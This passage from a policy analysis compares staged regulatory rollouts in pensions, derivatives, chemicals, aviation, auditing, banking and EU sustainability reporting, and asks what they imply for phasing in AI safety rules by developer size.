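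The margin rules appear to have worked, though less strongly than regulators predicted. Initial margin rose from 0.03 percent of the face value of uncleared derivatives in 2012 to between 0.12 and 0.16 percent in 2024, below the forecast of 0.5 percent. The Basel Committee and IOSCO suggest that firms may have moved more trades to clearing houses or chosen trading partners to keep their margin down. They also warn that the comparison is rough because the mix of trading relationships may have changed.

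The same survey found that firms that joined in 2021, five years after the largest dealers, were significant trading partners for banks of nearly every size. These firms had between €50 billion and €750 billion of derivatives, and some seem to act as regional centres. When regulators staged the rollout, they had wrongly assumed that a few giant dealers were at the centre of the market and everyone else traded around the edge.

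By the time the smaller firms joined, the industry had built much of what they needed. ISDA had published standard contracts and a shared model that now calculates about 90 percent of the margin exchanged. Even so, 30 percent of the banks in the survey reported major challenges with initial margin, particularly in arranging for outside custodians to hold it.

Small firms also had problems that the large dealers had never faced. The CFTC's Global Markets Advisory Committee's *Recommendations to Improve Scoping and Implementation of Initial Margin Requirements* (2020) proposed letting small dealers rely on their larger partners' margin calculations and giving firms six more months to finish their paperwork. It also discussed new investment funds started with a parent company's own money. The rules counted such a fund as part of its parent, so a tiny fund could have to post margin because its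 parent was large. The CFTC finalised relief for these funds only in July 2026, nearly four years after the last phase began, according to Simpson Thacher's *CFTC Finalizes Amendments to Uncleared Swap Margin Rules* (2026).

The rollout also never reached firms with less than $8 billion in derivatives, which are permanently exempt. Haynes and colleagues counted tens of thousands of them.

### Chemicals in the European Union

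REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register the substances they make or import in amounts of a tonne or more a year. For each one they submit a dossier on its properties and how people can use it safely. According to 3E, a firm that sells compliance services, the registration deadline was 2010 for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, 2013 for those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and May 2018 for those between 1 and 100 tonnes.

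Quantity is a reasonable first guess at how many people a chemical might harm, but some chemicals are dangerous even in small amounts. The EU therefore required the most hazardous substances in the 100-to-1,000-tonne band to meet the 2010 deadline along with the high-volume ones, as *2923 more chemicals registered by industry under REACH* notes. A similar rule for AI would combine a compute threshold with a power to add any model that tests have shown to be dangerous. Such exceptions work only if somebody already knows which chemicals or models are dangerous.

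Companies registered about 3,400 substances for the first deadline and 3,000 for the second. For the third, Viñas, of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), presented a forecast of up to 25,000 substances and 60,000 dossiers. ECHA received 33,363 dossiers, according to the Food Packaging Forum, and had completed registrations for 10,708 substances by September 2018.

ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018) reports that companies registered about 21,550 substances over the whole programme, well below the 30,000 that ECHA had projected. ECHA thought that production might have changed since the projection and that some companies might have decided registration wasn't worth the cost. A representative of UEAPME, a federation of small businesses, worried that companies that should have registered had not done so, according to the Food Packaging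 Forum. The total does not show whether companies stopped selling chemicals, in which case customers may have lost useful products, or kept selling them without registering, in which case the rule failed.

The totals are also weak evidence of the dossiers' quality. ECHA rejected about 1 percent of those submitted for 2018 and sent others back because information was missing, but a dossier can be complete and still rest on poor data. There were signs of haste at the 2013 deadline, when a significant number of the companies leading joint dossiers filed in the final days and put their partners under pressure. Counting AI developers' safety frameworks would likewise give a regulator only weak evidence of their quality.

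ECHA had expected small and medium-sized firms to make up a larger share of the last stage. They had submitted 14 percent of the dossiers in 2010 and 20 percent in 2013, according to Chemycal's *2013 REACH registration*. But ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists only 5,183 of 32,515 completed registrations, or 16 percent, as theirs. Small and medium-sized firms were a quarter of the companies but registered about four substances each, against seven for large companies. Most of the last stage therefore consisted of large companies registering their low-volume products. Because the stages were based on the volume of each product, large companies were in every stage, and a small company could be in the first if it sold enough of one substance.

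The last stage could still be harder for a small firm than the earlier ones. At the 2013 deadline, 82 percent of substances had a joint dossier, typically from about four companies. Viñas expected low-volume substances to have fewer companies sharing each one and less existing information, so more companies would have to produce new data. REACH requires less data on low-volume chemicals, which reduces the cost of testing, but fewer companies may share that cost. If the tests for a substance cost €60,000, four companies would pay €15,000 each, while a sole maker would pay the full amount.

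ECHA tried to learn from the earlier deadlines by sending a questionnaire to 705 small and medium-sized firms that had registered for the first time in 2013. It asked how they had coped with joint dossiers, official guidance and the submission software.

Joint dossiers could carry over to AI. If two hundred software firms fine-tune the same model for similar purposes, many of them could share one set of tests. A firm that does something unusual with an unusual model would have no one to share tests with, like the sole maker of a chemical.

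### Safety management in American aviation

A safety management system is an organised way for a company to look for hazards, judge how serious they are, and check that its remedies work. A 2015 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule has required airlines to have one since 2018, according to Vertical's *FAA issues final rule mandating SMS for part 135 operators* (2024). Charter firms, air tour companies and aircraft manufacturers could adopt one voluntarily, and many charter firms did.

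The FAA had to issue a new rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), to extend the duty to commuter and charter operators, commercial air tours and certain manufacturers. It acted partly because Congress had told it to, and partly on the advice of accident investigators and two advisory committees. The FAA's own review of the Boeing 737 MAX, after two fatal crashes, had also concluded in 2020 that manufacturers needed safety management systems, according to Runway Girl Network.

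The FAA's safety management system (SMS) rule long covered only airlines, but it now extends to many other companies. NAFA's *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators* counts about 1,848 charter and commuter operators, 694 air tour operators and 65 manufacturers in the new groups. Charter operators have until 28 May 2027 to declare that they comply, according to NATA's *Member Update* (2024). By then, the rule will have applied to airlines for about nine years.

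The FAA adapted the rule for the smallest operators, some of which consist of one pilot. Vertical Aviation International's *All Aboard the SMS Helo Is About to Take Off* lists 13 requirements from which certain single-pilot operators may be exempt. One is confidential hazard reporting (Gilbert 2024, *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators*), since a pilot who works alone has nobody to report to. Other changes helped everyone in the later group. According to the FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes*, the agency extended the time to comply from the proposed 24 months to 36. It also asked operators to submit a declaration of compliance instead of requiring FAA staff to accept each new system.

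That last choice eased a worry of the NBAA, which represents business aviation, that the FAA would lack the resources to approve and oversee thousands of new programmes. But it also means the FAA will know less about them. An operator can sincerely declare that it has a working system when it only has documents that nobody reads, and the FAA may not find out until it inspects.

Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said the extended rule would prevent accidents and save lives. He may well be right, but most of the new operators are still preparing for it, so there is no record yet to judge it by. If the systems do make flying safer, charter passengers will have waited nine years longer than airline passengers for a rule that protects them.

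### What the rollouts have in common

The pension, derivatives and chemicals rollouts all had dates for the last group before the first group began. Regulators moved the derivatives dates three times but set new ones each time, so the remaining firms would still come under the rules by default. No official had to find that the first stage had worked, which made these rollouts much closer to a single rule with staggered start dates than to a plan that waits for such a finding. Aviation had no date for a second stage, and the extension needed pressure from Congress and accident investigators.

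The rollouts were slow even with set dates. Getting from the first group to the last took more than five years in pensions, six in derivatives and over seven in chemicals, compared with about nine in aviation. The dates mainly made the outcome more certain. A small employer in 2013 could look up when the pension rules would apply to it, whereas a charter operator in 2016 could only guess whether the aviation rules would ever apply to it.

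Regulators also relied on facts that firms mostly had on record already, such as the number of employees or tonnes sold. Even so, some banks struggled to find out whether a trading partner was above the derivatives threshold, because that depended on the partner's whole corporate group. Training compute is harder to check than any of these measures.

Late joiners had help that the first firms lacked. Some of it was public, like NEST, but much of it came from the early stages, when large dealers paid for the contracts, software and custody services that smaller firms later used. This is one of the better arguments for staging in AI. If frontier developers spend several years and a lot of money improving tests for dangerous capabilities, a smaller developer might eventually run those tests cheaply. But the frontier developers would have to share the tests, and ISDA's members had a reason to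 share that AI companies may not have, because a margin calculation is useful only if both sides of the trade agree on it.

There is less evidence that regulators used early stages to test whether the duty itself was any good. They mostly revised timetables, paperwork and exemptions. British employers had the same basic duty in 2017 as in 2012, and the CFTC's advisers wanted to make the margin rules more workable without weakening their purpose. Aviation comes closest to a real revision because the 2024 rule also added requirements for airlines, according to the FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (2025). This matters for AI because supporters of starting with a few developers often say that it lets a government correct a bad standard before most organisations have to follow it. The four cases support the more modest claim that it lets a government correct how it administers a standard it already believes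 in.

None of the four is a controlled test of staging against a single start date. Cribb and Emmerson's comparison is close to an experiment, but it measures what automatic enrolment did to pension saving, not what would have happened if all 1.4 million employers had begun on the same day. A single start date might have overwhelmed the regulator, or it might have gone fairly well and given millions of people several more years of saving. The 704 firms in the original last phase for derivatives are the best evidence that an overload was likely, but regulators split that phase before it took effect.

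In the tax-code comparison, the government randomly varied the start dates within one group, so researchers could measure the effect of the duty with unusual confidence. A legislature that extended an incident-reporting duty to several thousand AI deployers could learn whether the duty changed anything, at almost no extra cost, by drawing lots to decide which of them start six months early.

### How AI differs

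The most obvious difference is that AI changes much faster. An employer with ten staff was much the same kind of organisation in 2017 as in 2012, and a chemical that was harmless at the first REACH deadline was still harmless at the last. The best open-weight AI models are only six or seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. If a government took six years to extend its standards from frontier developers to smaller ones, as the derivatives regulators did with their rules, the smaller developers might pass today's frontier in the first year and remain outside the standards for another five.

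Falling training costs make this worse. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given ability drops by two-thirds each year. After six years, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.4 × 10^23. Organisations that nobody had thought of as AI developers when the law passed could then afford it. A government could shorten the gaps between stages, but more firms would then come under the rules at once. The derivatives regulators split their last phase because they feared that so many newly covered firms would overwhelm the industry's capacity, even though the date had been public for years.

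The other major difference is how much harm one small organisation can do. An employer with three workers that ignores its pension duty harms three people. The 540 firms in the last derivatives phase together held about 3 percent of the market, so regulators could postpone their start date by two years without much danger to the financial system. In both cases, starting with the largest firms dealt with most of the problem early. The same may not be true of dangerous AI models, since a small developer's model could do as much damage as a large one's.

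Whether it makes sense to start with frontier developers depends largely on how many smaller developers can build a dangerous model, and how soon. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten frontier developers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, and 1,000 smaller developers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The yearly risk from the frontier developers together is about 1 percent, and the risk from the smaller ones is nearly 10 percent, even though each of them is ten times safer. Standards that covered only the frontier would leave about nine-tenths of the risk in place. But if only ten of the smaller developers could build such a model, their combined risk would be about 0.1 percent, and starting at the frontier would be as sensible as starting with large employers was in Britain.

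REACH is the most useful precedent for the first situation, since it put the most hazardous substances first, whatever the size of the company that made them. The pension rollout is a better guide for deployers. A hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters can harm its own patients, and a bank can harm its own applicants, so the potential damage grows roughly with the size of the organisation. A regulator could therefore start with the largest deployers, publish dates for the rest and provide something like NEST for those that can't manage alone, without leaving most of the risk until last.

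## Why do later stages get postponed or cancelled?

The pension, derivatives and chemicals rules reached their last groups because nobody managed to stop them, but opponents of other rules succeeded. Small American companies won six postponements of an audit duty and then, in 2010, a permanent exemption. In 2018 Congress released mid-sized banks from strict supervision, and in 2026 the European Union removed roughly four-fifths of the companies covered by its sustainability reporting law. Some of these decisions may have been right, so a cancelled stage does not by itself prove that the public was worse off.

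### The audit that small companies never had

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year. These are the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate and its assets safe. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls too and report on whether they work. In AI, the nearest equivalents are a developer's own risk assessment and an independent evaluator's review of it.

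The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began with companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, was at least $75 million. These companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, and smaller ones were to follow in April 2005. But the SEC repeatedly postponed the second date, eventually to June 2010, because of concerns about cost and about whether companies and auditors were ready, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO.

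The early costs were high. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. GAO agreed that the burden was disproportionate but wanted any relief to be "targeted and limited", according to the finance magazine CFO. In 2007 the SEC and the regulator of auditors simplified the rules to cut costs. Christopher Cox, then SEC chairman, told a House committee that costs would fall and that small companies needed no further delay, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox*. Managers of small companies started their own assessments that December, but the SEC kept postponing the auditor's check.

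Mondaq's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Section 404(b)* counts the October 2009 postponement as the sixth. The SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009) explains that many small companies might not have prepared because they were waiting for a staff study of the costs, which came out less than three months before the deadline. The agency said that everything was now in place and that it did not expect to postpone the requirement again.

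The new deadline applied to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2010. On 21 July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted the small companies from the audit. There were about 5,500 of them, or 61 percent of all public companies. Congress and the SEC have since widened the exemption twice, and the SEC now proposes to widen it again.

| Date | Companies without the duty |
|---|---|
| 2004 to 2010 | Public float under $75 million, through repeated postponements |
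| July 2010 | The same companies, permanently |
| 2012 | Newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion (now $1.235 billion), for up to five years |
| 2020 | Most companies with revenue under $100 million and a public float under $700 million |
| Proposed May 2026 | Every company that has not had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row, and most that have been public for less than five years |

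#### What the exemption cost and saved

Companies pay more for audits when they lose their exemption. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, among 98 companies in the year they lost it. This is close to the roughly $210,000 a year that the SEC estimated a newly exempt company would save, as reported in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies* (2020).

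The benefits are harder to measure. Researchers often count restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Between 2005 and 2011, exempt companies made up 60 percent of the companies GAO studied and almost 64 percent of those that restated, so they were almost a fifth more likely to restate than covered companies. Some of that gap is probably due to size, since small companies tend to have weaker controls whether or not an auditor tests them. Exempt companies that volunteered for the audit restated less often than those that did not (7.5 percent a year against 8.9 percent), but volunteers may have been more careful to begin with.

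Later figures are even less clear. According to SEC data that GAO cites, the small exempt companies made serious restatements at a rate of 2.5 percent a year between 2014 and 2016, about the same as the 2.7 percent for mid-sized companies that had the audit. Newly listed companies with the 2012 exemption had the highest rate, 4 percent, but they were also younger than the others.

Two academic studies go further than these raw comparisons and reach different conclusions. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It also estimated that operating performance was $719 million lower at companies that wrongly reported sound controls and so did not fix them. The study found that the same misreporting delayed a $935 million fall in share values. Shareholders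 who sold before the bad news came out gained at the buyers' expense, so the $935 million is not a pure loss. Even without that sum, the costs were nearly double the savings. All the exempt companies shared the savings, while the costs fell on the shareholders of a small number of them.

The 2020 exemption looks better. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (2019, last revised 2024), McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared companies just below the $100 million revenue line with those just above it, before and after the change. They found no evidence that the exempt companies' controls or accounts got worse. The comparison is good because the two groups were alike in most ways. However, it relies partly on reported weaknesses and misstatements, and some weaknesses may go unreported when auditors stop testing controls.

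Both studies may be right. The earlier exemption covered thousands of very small companies of every kind. The later one covered many biotechnology firms with valuable shares but few sales, whose investors care more about drug trials than about this year's accounts.

The newest proposal, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), is harder to defend as relief for small companies. It would merge several categories of company into two. The threshold for the larger category would rise from $700 million in public float to $2 billion, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), and companies below it would not need the audit. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to object, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the audit, 58 percent of those that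 need it now. They would include GE Vernova, an energy company with 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion, because the proposal also exempts companies with less than five years of public reporting. He says Congress meant the exemption for new companies as a temporary "on-ramp" and that the SEC would make it the permanent default.

### A higher threshold for American banks

The Dodd-Frank Act also introduced stricter supervision for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. In May 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. The new law exempted most banks below $100 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide how strictly to supervise those between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed chose lighter rules for most of them. Unlike the small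 companies under section 404(b), many of these banks had already been following the rules that Congress and the Fed relaxed.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had only recently passed $50 billion in assets when Congress raised the threshold. Its parent company then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

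Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review seven weeks later. He put the bank's managers first among the causes, because they had failed to manage basic risks from interest rates and withdrawals. He also criticised the Fed's supervisors for being slow to see how weak the bank was and to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

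Barr also blamed the changes that followed the 2018 law, which he thought had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. Managers would then have had to raise cash or change strategy months before the run.

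Others thought the threshold had little to do with the failure. Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, rejected the claim that they had caused it. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, pointed to poor management and supervision and warned against using the episode to justify much stricter rules for banks in general. Some strong evidence supports this view. The supervisors already had the power to act on their 31 warnings. The Fed's stress tests at the time were also based on a recession with falling interest rates, so they might well have missed the danger from rising ones.

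The failures of managers and supervisors are probably enough to explain the collapse. The old rules would have made it less likely, but nobody can show that they would have prevented it. The 2018 law also let the Fed keep stricter standards for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, so Congress didn't force the Fed to loosen them for a bank with $200 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank's growth is a more direct warning for AI. The lighter rules still required the bank to take a Fed stress test, but its first was not due until 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion in assets. A smaller AI developer could likewise pass a threshold and release a dangerous model before its new duties take effect.

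### Europe's sustainability reports

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, requires companies to publish detailed information on how they affect people and the environment, and on how matters such as climate change affect them. From the start, the directive set a date for each group of companies. Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees went first, for the 2024 financial year. Other large companies were due to follow for 2025, and small and medium-sized listed companies for 2026.

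Only the first wave started on time. In April 2025 the EU passed a "stop-the-clock" law that delayed the other two waves by two years. This gave legislators time to decide whether those companies should report at all. They agreed on a much narrower law in December, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 24 February 2026, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The law took effect on 18 March 2026, and governments have until 19 March 2027 to write the reporting changes into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

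The old test covered companies that met at least two of three conditions: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in total assets. The new one covers only companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. It exempts a commodity trader with 300 staff and €2 billion in turnover, and a cleaning company with 9,000 staff and €400 million in turnover, both of which would have had to report under the old test. The European Parliament had wanted an even higher threshold of 1,750 employees, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I*.

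*Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), from the consultancy Nexio Projects, estimates that about 80 percent of the companies the directive once covered no longer have to report. The true share may be higher, because the European Commission gave the same figure for its original proposal, which had the same employee threshold but much lower financial thresholds. The large companies still covered from the second wave will first report in 2028, on the 2027 financial year. The third wave has been cancelled, except for any listed company large enough to meet the new thresholds.

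The cut also applies to some companies in the first wave. Those with between 500 and 1,000 employees had already built their reporting systems, but they will leave the directive after the 2026 financial year, and national governments can release them sooner.

Legislators wanted to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive, according to RegFollower. They also wanted to limit what Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026) calls the "trickle-down effect", in which large companies pass their obligations on to smaller ones. For example, a carmaker that must report its supply chain's emissions may send a long questionnaire to a workshop with twenty staff. This is a real burden, and in AI the forty-person software firm might face a similar one if every hospital asked it for different safety documents.

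But the EU can't have learned much from the first wave before it began to cut the rest. Janknecht notes in *EU Omnibus I Finalized* that the final law appeared exactly a year after the Commission proposed it, so the proposal dates from late February 2025, when first-wave companies were just starting to publish reports. Legislators could see what the reports had cost to prepare, but investors had barely had time to use them.

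### Why later stages are easy to stop

Organisations that a later stage would cover have a strong reason to lobby against it, and they know from the start date how long they have. In 2015, when Silicon Valley Bank had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged the Senate to raise the $50 billion threshold before the bank reached it. Small biotechnology companies told the SEC that they would spend the savings from the 2020 exemption on scientists and clinical trials. Often nobody campaigns for the later stage to go ahead. In 2009 the SEC said it had received no information suggesting that the postponements had affected competition, although large companies that already paid for an audit might have been expected to demand the same of their smaller competitors. The people a later stage would protect may not know that it exists.

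Costs also appear sooner and more clearly than benefits. Companies know what they pay for an audit, but nobody can identify the fraud it prevented. Suppose 1,000 smaller AI developers each spend $50,000 a year on safety tests, and the tests lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The tests prevent an expected $100 million in damage a year and cost $50 million. But even without them, there would be no disaster in 997 years out of 1,000, so a legislator reviewing the first five years will almost certainly see $250 million in costs and no visible benefit.

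Staging makes this worse because costs are usually highest at the start, just when opponents of the next stage are collecting evidence. The average cost of the section 404(b) audit fell from about $821,000 to $584,000 after the 2007 reforms, according to an SEC study cited by GAO. By then, the audit was known as a burden that small companies could not bear. *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007) found qualified support for the view that the Act had hurt small firms, "at least initially".

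A successful first stage can weaken the case for the second. In 2009 the SEC noted that the companies already covered by section 404 made up an overwhelming majority of the value of the US stock market. The 5,500 companies still waiting held little of investors' money, so Congress could exempt them and still say it had protected most investors. The same argument would be much weaker for AI, because a dangerous model can do great harm even if few people use it, but it will be tempting if a few frontier developers have most of the users.

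Each delay also discourages preparation for the next date. By 2009, 435 exempt companies had volunteered for the audit, 70 percent more than the year before, and GAO thinks some of them expected it to become compulsory soon. They paid for an audit that their competitors then never had to buy. After the exemption became permanent, the number of volunteers fell to 299 by 2011. Companies that remember such episodes may reasonably wait to prepare until a deadline is certain, and the regulator then finds them unprepared.

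A rollout that takes five or more years will usually outlast a government, or at least its priorities. President Trump signed the 2018 bank law, and SEC chairmen he appointed led the agency when it adopted the 2020 exemption and proposed the 2026 one. But a change of party explains only part of the pattern. Democrats controlled Congress and the White House when the Dodd-Frank Act exempted small companies in 2010, and members of both parties voted for the 2018 law. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission when it proposed the sustainability directive and when it later proposed to cut the directive. By then, Europe's leaders had become more worried about slow growth, a concern that also helped to delay the EU's duties on high-risk AI.

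Reviews give opponents of a later stage more chances to stop it. The Dodd-Frank Act ordered the SEC to study whether to extend relief to companies with between $75 million and $250 million in public float. Center for Audit Quality's *CAQ Alert 2011-11* (2011) reports that the staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection, or that an exemption would by itself bring more companies to the stock market. Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011) reported that some members of Congress already wanted wider relief. Congress exempted newly listed companies in 2012, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many of the companies that its staff had studied. The Council of Institutional Investors complained that the agency appeared to be reversing its conclusions, according to Strategic Finance's *The Undoing of SOX 404(b)*. At a June 2025 hearing, House Subcommittee on Capital Markets'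 *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), members considered a draft bill to revise the thresholds.

If each review has a 20 percent chance of ending a duty, the duty has only a 41 percent chance of surviving four reviews. Reviews are still useful for correcting a law's mistakes, but their design affects the outcome. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a review could release AI developers from the law but could not extend it to more of them.

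### When cancelling is the right decision

A government that starts with a few organisations in order to learn must be willing to act on what it learns. If the first stage shows that a duty does little good, or that it can't be made affordable for smaller organisations, cancelling the next stage means the method has worked. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) found in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* that the internal control audit still cost small companies proportionately more even after the 2007 reforms. They took this as some support for the exemption, but said it didn't prove that the costs were greater than the benefits.

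The timing of a decision is one clue to whether it was a sound response or a political retreat. The SEC made the 2020 exemption after 15 years of experience with the audit. Some critics had argued that investors needed the audit most at the low-revenue companies being exempted. The SEC replied, citing new analysis, that share prices fell no further after restatements at these companies than at others. The EU began its cut before it could have had comparable evidence.

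Another clue is whether the exemption fits the reason given for it. A fixed audit fee is a good reason to exempt a company with $20 million in revenue, but GE Vernova can easily afford the fee and already pays it. If cost is the problem, a government would normally try to make the duty cheaper first and see whether that was enough. The SEC tried this in 2007, with some success, but Congress exempted small companies before any of them had to obtain the cheaper audit.

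The best evidence comes from comparing organisations on either side of the exemption threshold. McCallen and colleagues could look for errors in both groups' accounts because exempt companies still had to publish theirs. Even this comparison can mislead if companies limit their size to stay exempt, as some did under section 404.

By these tests, the 2020 exemption was probably a sound decision. The 2010 exemption looks more doubtful, given the costs that Ge and colleagues found. The bank case is mixed. Lighter rules might have been sensible for a well-run $60 billion bank, but they were not sensible for one that had tripled in size in two years. It is too early to judge the EU's cut, and having so few companies left to report may make a good comparison harder.

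An AI regulator could have less evidence than any of these. Suppose that after three years a legislature cancels the stage that would have required smaller developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If those developers publish nothing and report no incidents, nobody will know whether their models were safe or just hadn't been checked. The regulator could find out by testing a random sample of, say, 30 exempt models a year. If the sample turned up nothing serious, and tests at frontier developers had rarely found a danger that the developers had missed, the legislature would have good grounds to cancel the stage. If five of the 30 models gave real help with a biological weapon, the legislature would find it very hard to justify cancelling because of the cost of the tests.

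## Do size thresholds create a two-tier market?

If a government cancels the later stages of a rollout, or never plans any, frontier developers remain under stricter rules than the smaller developers they compete with. People who warn that this creates a two-tier market can mean either of two opposite things.

One worry is that exempt firms will undercut regulated ones. Suppose a hospital can buy a letter-drafting tool from a frontier developer for $100,000 a year or from a smaller developer for $90,000. The smaller developer can charge less partly because it doesn't pay for safety tests. If the hospital can't tell which tool is safer, it will probably buy the cheaper one, and more patients will depend on untested models.

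The opposite worry is that buyers will shun the exempt firms. The frontier developer can show the hospital a safety framework and an auditor's report. If the hospital's insurer demands these documents from every supplier, the smaller developer must pay for an audit the law doesn't require or lose the customer.

Both could happen in the same country. A marketing agency might buy the cheapest model while a bank insists on an audited one. But the remedies conflict, because extending the duties to smaller developers would stop them from undercutting anyone but also impose the full cost of an audit on firms that may already struggle to afford one.

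### Why lighter duties for small firms can make sense

Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms "tiering". Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, model a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they do to others. Collecting the tax costs both the firm and the regulator money. They show that if compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, tiered rules can in some circumstances leave some people better off than uniform rules would, and nobody worse off.

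Suppose a yearly safety check costs $200,000 at any firm and prevents $1,000 of harm per customer. At a firm with 5,000 customers, it prevents $5 million of harm. At a firm with 50 customers, it prevents $50,000, so exempting that firm saves society $150,000. Large firms' cost advantage seems to persist over time, according to AcaWiki's *Does Size Matter?*, a summary of a paper on small-business exemptions. The summary adds that where compliance has no fixed cost, the case for an exemption depends on the rule.

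The example assumes that harm grows with the number of customers, which is true of most deployers but not of a developer whose model could help someone make a weapon. Tiering theory therefore supports exempting small deployers much more strongly than it supports exempting every small developer.

Mid-sized firms often bear the heaviest compliance burden. Research on American employers published in Fortune (2024) found that firms with around 500 employees spend about 47 percent more per employee on compliance than small firms and 18 percent more than large ones. Research from the Cato Institute attributes this kind of pattern to fixed costs and tiering. Small firms are exempt from many rules, and large firms can hand the work to specialists, while a mid-sized firm has lost the exemption but is still too small to spread the cost. In AI, a developer just past a size threshold would be in this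 position.

### Deciding whether to grow past a line

Tiering can also discourage small firms from growing, as the Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* warns. Suppose a developer has trained a model above the compute threshold and has annual revenue just under $500 million. Once it crosses that line, it will have to write a safety framework and hire auditors, at a cost of $6 million a year. If it keeps 10 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit, it will need another $60 million in annual revenue to cover that cost.

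A new contract for $40 million would add $4 million in profit and $6 million in compliance costs, so the developer would lose $2 million a year by signing it. It would break even on a $60 million contract and gain $4 million on a $100 million one. A developer with these costs would rather stay at $499 million than earn anything between $500 million and $560 million.

If many firms make the same calculation, the result will be bunching, with unusually many firms just below the threshold and a gap just above it. How much this matters depends on how fast firms grow. A company whose revenue triples every year would pass from $500 million to $560 million in under six weeks, so turning customers away would make little sense. An established software company growing at 5 percent a year would spend more than two years in that range.

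The calculation also changes if customers value the audit. Suppose an auditor's report would bring in another $80 million of sales. The developer would gain $8 million in profit for $6 million in costs, and would want to cross the threshold. Dharmapala (2016) uses this logic to study American companies in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*. Firms should gather just above the threshold if a duty mainly makes them more trusted, and just below it if the duty mainly costs them money. Where they gather is therefore evidence about which of the two worries is more realistic.

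### French firms with 49 workers

When a French firm reached 50 workers, it had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report on its labour contracts every month, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied the effects in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), using tax records on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main results are for about 200,000 manufacturers.

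In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it drops sharply between 49 and 50 workers. Of French firms with 49 workers, 12 percent had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52. Firms just below 50 workers were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some of them would have grown without the threshold.

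Garicano and colleagues estimated how many firms of each size France would have without the rules, then worked out what cost would explain the difference from the actual numbers. They concluded that crossing the 50-worker threshold was like paying a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the total cost at about a fifth of an average yearly wage for a firm with 50 workers, and nearly one and a half yearly wages for a firm with 100. Firms that would otherwise have had between 50 and 58 workers found it worthwhile to stop at 49.

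Garicano and colleagues put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The 2.3 percent estimate ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 percent depending on how quickly firms become harder to manage as they grow. The GDP figures also count compliance costs as waste, though Garicano and colleagues allow that a safety committee might prevent accidents and so save public money. The bunching itself is much more certain than its estimated cost to the country.

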